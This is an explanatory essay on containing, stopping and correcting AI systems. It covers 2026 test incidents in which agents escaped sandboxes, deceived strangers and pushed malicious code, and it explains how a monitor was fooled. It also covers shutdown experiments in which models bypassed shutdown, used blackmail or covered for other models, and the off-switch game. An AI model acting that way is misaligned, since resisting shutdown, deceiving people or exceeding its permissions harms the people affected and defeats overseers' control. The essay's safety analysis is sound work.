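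AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so its case was not an escape. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped every run within about an hour.

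The OpenAI incident is unlikely to have been a stunt to show off powerful models, because Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were such a stunt, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

### Would better isolation have been enough?

Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This seems right, since isolation would have stopped all seven runs whatever the models were inclined to do, and it is a strong reason to treat the incidents as failures of containment. The setup also mattered in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, where its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of the original rate when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers.

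The other cases show why isolation is only a partial solution. OpenAI's sandbox was meant to be closed, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the software around it. AISI's agents were allowed to use the internet, and some used it to deceive strangers. Models misbehaved when the boundary was open by mistake, when it was open on purpose and when it was closed. However, all of these cases were hacking exercises with safeguards off, and many of the tasks were impossible or seemed so. These exercises provide little evidence about how agents behave on ordinary tasks, such as booking a train.

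Many useful agents also cannot work in isolation. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, points out that personal agents share email, chat and documents, much as OpenAI's agents shared an internal service. Green warns that a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, could move through these shared channels. A personal assistant would be much less useful if it could not send email, so its developers have to rely partly on it behaving safely.

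A model's faulty reasoning can also mislead the system monitoring it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The same error could therefore defeat both the model's own good behaviour and the monitor, which Anthropic might have counted as separate safeguards. Other monitors would have caught the attack, including the filters on Anthropic's public models, but the company had turned those off for the test.

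The two explanations call for different fixes, and developers need both. An engineer can quickly close a connection and check that it is closed. Changing a model's behaviour takes longer and is harder to verify, but the change still helps when someone forgets to close the connection.

### Pathogens that left laboratories

Microbiologists have had accidents of this kind for much longer. On 2 April 1979, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without knowing the filter was missing. The government blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. In *The Sverdlovsk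 Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

The origin of the 1977 influenza is less clear. A type of flu that had disappeared twenty years earlier came back in China and the Soviet Union, then spread around the world. It mostly infected people under about 26, who were too young to have been exposed to it before. Influenza normally changes from year to year, but this virus closely matched strains from around 1950, which suggests that it had been kept frozen since then. It may have escaped from a laboratory, but Michelle Rozo and Gigi Kwik Gronvall thought a vaccine trial that used live virus was more likely, in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015).

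SARS, a severe respiratory disease, killed nearly 800 people before health authorities ended the epidemic in July 2003. Within a year the virus had infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. In Singapore, a student studying a different virus caught SARS from a contaminated sample. In Taiwan, a researcher caught it while cleaning up spilled waste. Neither infected anyone else. The Beijing laboratory had used virus that its staff wrongly believed they had killed. Two researchers there fell ill. One infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected others. The Beijing outbreak had nine cases in all.

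Several of these accidents resemble the ones at Anthropic and Irregular because people relied on one barrier and did not check it. None of them closely resembles OpenAI's accident. A spore gets out only if there is already a gap in its path, and engineers can test a filter with particles of a known size. AI agents, however, search for gaps, and OpenAI's agents told one another what they had found. A test showing that a sandbox can hold one model may therefore be weak evidence that it will hold the next.

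The AI accidents were easier to deal with in two other respects. The agents left detailed records, so Anthropic could find a January incident in August, while the origin of the 1977 flu is still disputed almost fifty years later. The agents also stopped when their runs ended or when staff shut them down, so the 2026 cases were failures of containment, not loss of control. A virus, by contrast, reproduces in the people it infects, and descendants of the 1977 strain circulated until 2009.

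### Detection, reporting and licensing

The next table compares how long it took for someone to trace each accident to its source.

| Accident | How it got out | Time until someone traced it | Who first noticed trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk anthrax, 1979 | Missing filter, by Alibek's account | 13 years until the state admitted it | Local doctors |
| Influenza, 1977 | Disputed | Still unresolved | Health officials |
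| SARS in Beijing, 2004 | Virus that staff thought was dead | About four weeks after the first illness | Hospital doctors |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Software flaws that agents found | A week after the intrusion ended | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Connection left open by mistake | Up to seven months | Anthropic, in old records |
| AISI, July 2026 | Internet access granted on purpose | Three days after the first action | AISI's security team |

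When a pathogen escapes, people fall ill and doctors notice. An AI agent's intrusion may have no visible effects, so the developer has to look for it. Anthropic's incidents went undetected for months because the company mostly checked samples of its test records after the fact, and two of the victims noticed nothing wrong.

Laws often require laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens to prevent escapes and to report them. In the United States, a laboratory must register before it can hold certain pathogens, submit to inspections and report a release immediately. China introduced national rules for laboratory biosafety in November 2004, months after the Beijing outbreak. Under the international health rules that governments adopted in 2005, a country must notify the World Health Organization of any SARS case within 24 hours of assessing it. Legal duties do not guarantee honesty, however.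 The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, and an honest account of Sverdlovsk would have exposed its violation.

Nobody needed a licence to run the 2026 AI tests. The nearest equivalent is a set of practices that Anthropic now asks outside organisations to follow when they test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Before each test, they should verify that the sandbox is sealed and that every task has a solution. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. During the test, a monitor should be able to stop any run that goes out of bounds. These practices resemble biosafety rules, but Anthropic both wants the test results and writes and enforces the rules.

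European law may provide some outside enforcement. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The European Commission's AI Office had asked both companies for information because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

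The main legal dispute is about the Act's exemption for research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, which legal experts had questioned in October. The Act does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but it uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a test that reaches the real world by mistake.

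If the exemption applies, the law will barely regulate some of the riskiest work, in which developers run their newest models with safeguards turned off. Biosafety rules, by contrast, are strictest inside the laboratory. Lawmakers presumably exempted AI research because they assumed that a model on a developer's own computers could not hurt anyone else. The 2026 incidents have made that assumption much harder to defend.

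### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. Writing after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, he identified two dangerous properties. The first is complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next and leaves people little time to step in. Chemical plants are tightly coupled because a reaction continues while staff work out what has gone wrong, unlike a post office, where parcels can wait if a van breaks down.

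In a system with both properties, small faults will eventually combine into an accident. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact in new ways. Perrow thought society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because no improvement in management would make them safe enough.

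Other researchers were more hopeful. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They found that these high-reliability organisations put safety first, keep backups, train constantly and treat small errors as warnings. They also give authority to whoever can see the problem, so even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck can halt a landing.

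Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near misses in a record that had seemed to support the optimists, because no weapon had ever exploded by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with flashing lights.

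In 1968 a bomber with four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, an American base in Greenland. It was there as a safety measure, so that if the base's early-warning radar went silent, the crew could report whether the cause was a Soviet attack or a breakdown. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had hit the radar, or one of its bombs had exploded, commanders might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked. The AI tests of 2026 were also safety measures that created a danger of their own. Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the evidence better, partly because secrecy and fear of blame kept the military from learning from its mistakes.

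Normal accident theory is hard to test. A long period without an accident does not refute it, since one could still happen, and nobody has a good measure of complexity or coupling. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins even doubted that the theory explained Three Mile Island. A similar malfunction had occurred at an Ohio reactor in 1977, and an engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but the company had not sent them by the time of the 1979 accident. On this view, the accident was a much more ordinary kind of failure, in which managers had a warning and did not act on it.

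The incidents in Irregular's environments do not fit Perrow's theory well. An open connection is a single fault, and someone could have stopped the Anthropic runs during the many hours they lasted, but nobody was watching. A routine check before each run, of the kind high-reliability organisations insist on, would probably have prevented the incidents. AISI came closer to that standard, since its staff stopped everything within an hour of the alert. But its decision to allow internet access dated from when models were weaker, and it admits that it did not revisit the decision soon enough.

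OpenAI's accident has the complexity that Perrow described. The company had good reasons to train a model for persistence and teamwork, to give its agents a shared service and to set them hard tasks. Together, these choices produced a coordinated attack that nobody had planned. But the coupling was loose at first, so people had enough time to act on the warnings, as people also had at Three Mile Island in Hopkins's account. OpenAI had alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and it restarted the tests on 7 July without understanding what the agents' messages meant. On 27 June, its staff had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas an aircraft carrier's crew stops when something looks wrong and needs a reason to resume.

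The high-reliability account therefore explains most of what went wrong in 2026, and it suggests that better-run tests could have prevented much of it. Perrow's theory is more relevant to what happened after 11 July, when the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. A team as quick as AISI's might still have interrupted them. If future agents can do the same in ten minutes, good operating habits will help much less, and developers will have to depend on barriers and automatic shutdowns set up beforehand.

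## Stopping or correcting a system that is already running

Switching off a computer stops any AI program running on it, but somebody first has to notice that something is wrong and find out which programs are responsible and where they are running. Somebody with enough authority then has to decide to stop them, and somebody has to carry out that decision and check that nothing is still running. Software can do some of these jobs automatically, but the shutdown fails if any of them is not done.

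### From noticing to confirming

OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until a week after it had ended. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, found that detection depends mostly on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. Even when detection works, it can be too slow. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to reconstruct the controls at a typical leading developer, including a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that acts once every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time, so staff might give the right order only after the damage was done.

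Misbehaving copies of a popular model are hard to find because many copies run at once, in several data centres, and most are doing harmless work for customers. Staff who cannot tell which copies are misbehaving must either stop them all or guess. In a large crisis, it may not be clear whose system is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was behind the attack.

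The decision to stop or correct a running system can fail because there is no rule for when to act or because nobody has the authority to act. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' published safety frameworks name someone who can expand a system's use, but nobody with the authority to pause or restrict it. Companies may have assigned that authority privately, but outsiders cannot check.

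Even promptly ordering an AI agent to stop may not end all the activity it started. The agent may have launched other programs, scheduled a task for next week or left notes that another agent will read and follow. The owner's off switch also will not work on copies stored on computers the owner does not control.

### Why a goal-directed system might resist

The system itself may also resist shutdown. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro pointed out that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a system could resist even if nobody had built in a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to make the same point.

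In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues called the desired alternative a "corrigible" system. Such a system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. An obvious way to build one is to reward it for shutting down on request, but the system does better by avoiding shutdown if the reward is too small, and by getting someone to press the shutdown button if the reward is too large. Soares and colleagues tried to balance these incentives exactly. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such a robot has no reason to resist shutdown, but also no reason to repair a broken shutdown button.

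Elliott Thornley later proved a more general result. Under six assumptions about how an agent forms preferences, it will try to prevent shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on, and try to cause shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it is shut down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that the result describes an agent nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down gives an AI system new evidence that carrying on may be dangerous. The request may also matter in its own right to a system that gives some weight to what people want. Thorstad adds that a system may have many goals, and that a catastrophe would keep it from achieving many of them.

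This is a good reply to anyone who thinks resistance is close to inevitable, but it depends on the system having learned some regard for people's wishes. Developers cannot yet verify that from the system's weights or from a clean test record.

Another approach is to remove the agent's preference for running longer. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents, in small grid-based games, to choose at random between short and long runs while collecting as many coins as possible in each. Thorstad objects that such an agent passes up a longer run about half the time, no matter how many coins the extra moves would bring. An assistant that was equally neutral about whether to finish a week-long job would be safer to switch off but hard to sell.

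### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot that is trying to benefit a human would leave its off switch enabled. In their model, the robot is considering an action but is not certain what the human wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of

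0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

A perfect human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−20) = 6.8.

This is slightly less than 7, so a robot whose only goal is to help would bypass the human. The human's veto prevents 1.6 points of expected harm but loses 1.8 points by wrongly blocking good actions. With these numbers, waiting for the human is worse than acting directly once the human errs more than about 18% of the time. The threshold depends heavily on how confident the robot is.

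| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Value of waiting for a human who errs 20% of the time | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2% |

A robot has reason to defer to people when it is uncertain what they want and treats their judgement as reliable. If it is 99% sure what they want, it will tolerate hardly any human error, even when its confidence is misplaced. Sometimes a robot would be right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. The danger is that a more capable system may come to treat most adults' judgement as no more reliable than a toddler's.

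The human in their own model errs mainly when little is at stake, which is a more favorable assumption about the human than a flat 20% error rate. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a simple probability of error, much like the example here, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any pattern of mistakes.

A more troubling objection is that even a perfect human may not be enough. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the AI each know something the other does not. In one example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely. Matching code scores 3 points on the old system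 and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly and scores −1, but new code on the old system crashes the computer and scores −5.

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person's best policy is to approve only on the new system, and the average score is 1 point. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to 1.75. Both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake, yet under the best plan the assistant acts without asking half the time. A full explanation from the assistant would solve this problem, since the person could then make every decision. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, made the assistant defer less.

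*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists further conditions. If the robot can learn what people want in some other way, it may do best to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Ryan Carey showed that a robot with wrong starting beliefs about human values or competence can resist correction even in a framework designed to prevent this. More hopefully, Paul Christiano has suggested that rewarding deference in training could make it a stable habit. This may be more relevant to current models, since their developers do not build them to calculate expected benefits to a human. The game is best read as a warning that a system with good intentions may still disobey.

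### What the shutdown experiments show

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether current models resist shutdown by giving thirteen of them a series of maths problems and warning them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) bypassed the shutdown and carried on between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

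Google DeepMind researchers examined the same test and blamed unclear instructions for the models' resistance to shutdown. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, in its written reasoning, often treated the shutdown warning as part of the puzzle. In one case it compared the warning to an announcement in an escape room that taking the key will end the game early, which the player assumes is the real challenge to get around. Clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in Gemini and in two OpenAI models. Thorstad notes that it also disappeared when the researchers told the models that a more capable system was about to replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a strong survival drive.

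Critical commenters on the DeepMind post argued that this explanation concedes the main point. They said a model that blocks its own shutdown to finish a maths quiz is following Omohundro's reasoning, whether or not it cares about survival. Better instructions, they argued, can fix each case somebody has thought of, but nobody can list them all. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a model which takes its goals from its instructions is much easier to control than one with lasting goals of its own, because the instructions can put obedience first. Another commenter pointed to an earlier Anthropic experiment in which most models used blackmail to avoid being replaced, even though they had no assigned goal. Anthropic thought this probably had several causes, including faulty reasoning and the models' suspicion of the set-up.

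Newer results are mixed. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that in March 2026, Google DeepMind found that scheming to avoid shutdown almost disappeared when researchers removed language stressing the task's importance. Business users rarely write such language. Weeks later, a team led by Dawn Song at Berkeley left that language out and still found that all seven models it tested would protect another model from shutdown. Some inflated the other model's scores or interfered with the shutdown, while Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to take part. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time when another model was present, compared with 1% when alone. Song's team does not know why, and suggests explanations ranging from role-play to a real motive to preserve models.

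All of these scenarios were staged, and agents in the 2026 test escapes stopped when staff shut them down, so the experiments are weak evidence of a survival drive. They are better evidence that a model may misread or override a request to stop, which is a problem for operators whatever the motive. A switch should therefore work from outside the model, by cutting off its computing power or access, without relying on the model's cooperation. Song's results complicate this because many companies use one AI system to supervise another, and oversight fails at the first step if the supervising system covers for the other.

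### Correcting a product that people rely on

Shutting a system down entirely is drastic, and developers usually want to correct it and keep it running. OpenAI did this quickly in 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that trials with users had gone well and that it had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It began restoring the earlier version on 28 April and finished about a day later, at a time when some 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

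The rollback worked because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and had kept the old version. Users also lost very little from it. But when the company launched GPT-5 that August and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many users protested, including some who described the model as a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. By then, OpenAI reported, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, though at ChatGPT's size that probably still meant hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI had full technical control and the model did nothing to prevent its removal, but user demand kept it available for six more months.

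David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change has become slow and expensive. His example was the car. An early British royal commission thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood traffic and pollution, decades later, they had built their towns around driving. Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people can still reverse cheaply after finding a mistake.

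AI systems that run on a developer's servers do well by this standard, since few mature technologies can be corrected for 500 million people in a day. But the dilemma also arises sooner. Cars took decades to become indispensable, whereas GPT-4o had devoted users little more than a year after its launch. Companies that build an AI system into their daily work face a similar problem, and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported that shutdown orders raise concerns about business continuity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people can hand over decisions without losing control, as long as they keep the right to decide and some way of replacing the system. For example, a hospital that could return to its old scheduling software in an hour can accept a shutdown that would paralyse a hospital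 with no backup.

### Reactors and grounded aircraft

In an emergency, control rods can enter a nuclear reactor's core and end the chain reaction within seconds. But the radioactive material already produced keeps giving off heat, at first about 6% or 7% of the reactor's full power. An hour later it still gives off around 1.5%, or some 45 megawatts in a large reactor, and pumps must carry that heat away. At Fukushima in 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami arrived less than an hour later and flooded the backup generators. The cooling failed, and all three cores melted.

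Stopping an AI agent does not recall the emails it has sent, restore the records it has changed or do the work that other people were expecting from it. After a reactor shuts down, its decay heat follows a known curve, so engineers can calculate how much cooling they will need and for how long. The work left after an agent stops is harder to predict because it depends on what the agent was doing, which somebody has to reconstruct from its records. A shutdown plan needs to cover that work as well as stopping the program.

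Aviation has a better record of stopping many copies of one product. In March 2019, after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, regulators around the world grounded the type, which numbered nearly 400 aircraft. Planes already in the air could finish their flights, since an aircraft cannot be safely shut down in flight. Every airliner has a registration number and a known operator, so the planes were easy to find, and a grounded one could not take off unnoticed. Airlines lost a great deal of money but had other planes to fly.

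Regulators took longer to decide to ground the Boeing 737 MAX than to carry out the grounding. After the first crash, in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and 157 people died in the second crash. Even then, China and several other countries grounded the plane before the United States did. An AI developer that hosts its own model can find and stop its copies at least as easily as an airline can find and ground its planes. The 737 MAX case suggests that the developer may still wait too long, especially when the evidence shows only a probability of harm and stopping would bring certain losses.

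### Last resorts

If a dangerous system had spread to computers around the world, no single company could switch it off. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

One way to stop a running AI system is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment the pulses would disable, since a windowless building with metal walls weakens them about tenfold and data centres may be similarly protected. The pulses would probably damage the power grid badly. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate.

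Shutting down the internet would be less violent but might not work. It has no central switch, and its traffic can take many routes, including more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. The easiest target may be the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of its twelve main operators are US organisations. But stored copies would keep most of the directory working for about a day, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. A shutdown would at best contain the system, and people would then have to track it down without the internet.

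Vermeer also considers releasing other software against the rogue system, either to use up the computing power it needs or to find and delete its copies. Such tools are speculative and could themselves get out of control. Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, but deliberately leaves out more local steps, such as cutting power to particular data centres. Those steps would be far less destructive where people know which data centres to cut off.

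*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) follows the definition of loss of control in separating cases where recovery is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. Costly cases call for a response plan. No response plan can help once recovery is impossible, so the only useful work is to make recovery possible in advance, even if it would still be costly. One example is giving power plants physical shutdowns that humans control, since software cannot override an open circuit breaker.

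In the costly cases, the response also depends on whether the system is working against its controllers. If trading agents set off a spiral of reactions to one another, an automatic circuit breaker can interrupt them, just as stock exchanges halt trading and nuclear reactors drop their control rods. A system that evades control will adapt, so Gruetzemacher recommends that people escalate their response step by step, from isolating a few machines to cutting off networks or power. In both cases, responders contain the system first, and they must remove the threat before lifting the containment because a hidden copy could start again.

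This is a sensible order of work, and the automatic breakers could be installed now at fairly low cost. However, the framework leaves out detection and verification, which are where the real shutdowns of 2026 went wrong. It may also become clear only afterwards when recovery went from costly to impossible, so a government that waits to be sure recovery is still possible may wait too long.

### Who should hold the switch

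US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, cut off users and suspend individual accounts. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to save the weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had obeyed, which the government would then verify. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. A company could appeal within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the appeal.

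The bill would fix several weaknesses by naming someone who can decide, requiring confirmation, and asking regulators to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure. At present the government has to improvise. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), claims that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models. In August Lieu's office urged Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year. The legislation tracker PolicySoup, in *H.R. 9917 (119th) Legislative Design*, lists the bill as being with the House Committee on Homeland Security.

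The bill may not cover its sponsors' main example, the attack on Hugging Face. It defines an incident as something that happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack happened during a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, but the text does not settle the point. The research exemption in European law creates a similar problem. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) adds that the government would still depend on the companies' cooperation, since it has no switch of its own.

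Some developers want to train models to accept shutdown. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to apply a revised version from 2027. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. The main difficulty is deciding who is authorised, because a customer, a developer and a government may each claim to be the right person.

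A US appeals court faced that conflict in September 2026. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

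The government's concern is reasonable, because an army that relies on a model in combat cannot accept that a supplier might change it or turn it off halfway through. But the *AI Kill Switch Act* would require the same supplier to keep the ability to do both. Removing the developer's influence over the model after delivery would prevent the developer from misusing it, but would also prevent the developer from repairing a dangerous fault. The army would then need its own engineers, monitoring and off switch, and would have to be willing to turn off a system it had chosen to depend on.

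Dividing the power to stop a system would help. A customer could stop its own agents, a developer could stop the whole service, and a government could order either of them to act, with advance notice to hospitals or armed forces that need time to switch to an alternative. Pausing a system unnecessarily usually does less harm than failing to pause it when necessary, so stopping should require only one of these parties to act, while restarting should require evidence that somebody has found and fixed the fault. In aviation, for example, the 737 MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, until the regulator had approved new software and new pilot training. OpenAI, by contrast, restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* sets no conditions for restarting a system.

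## Copies that cannot be recalled: released models, encryption software and engineered organisms

Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor its government can switch off all the copies that strangers have saved.

### What a developer gives up

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can log and filter requests, ban a customer who seems to be planning an attack, and repair or withdraw the model. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering it, but everyone who already had the file could keep using and sharing it.

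As with stolen weights, users can run a released model without any filter and train away its refusals. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of altered versions that no longer refuse harmful requests are in circulation. Some open models hardly need altering. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it.

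*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have the same weakness when developers let customers retrain them. Researchers stripped the safeguards from OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo this way for less than a dollar. A hosted model is therefore not necessarily safe, but its host can inspect the training data, close the customer's account or end the retraining service, none of which the publisher of an open model can do.

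### Safeguards built to last

Training a model not to reveal dangerous knowledge leaves most of that knowledge in place. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes "unlearning" methods, which are meant to erase knowledge, as hiding it instead. Preventing the model from learning it in the first place is more promising.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several fairly small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on the same general collection of text. For some models, they first removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words. For another, a small AI classifier checked part of the flagged material so that harmless biology could stay in. The stricter filter, which used only the word list, removed about 8% to 9% of documents.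 The classifier added less than 1% to the computing required.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about the dangerous topics, scoring no better than chance in one format, but did about as well on everything else. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added afterwards. Retraining on encyclopedia articles quickly undid the added safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

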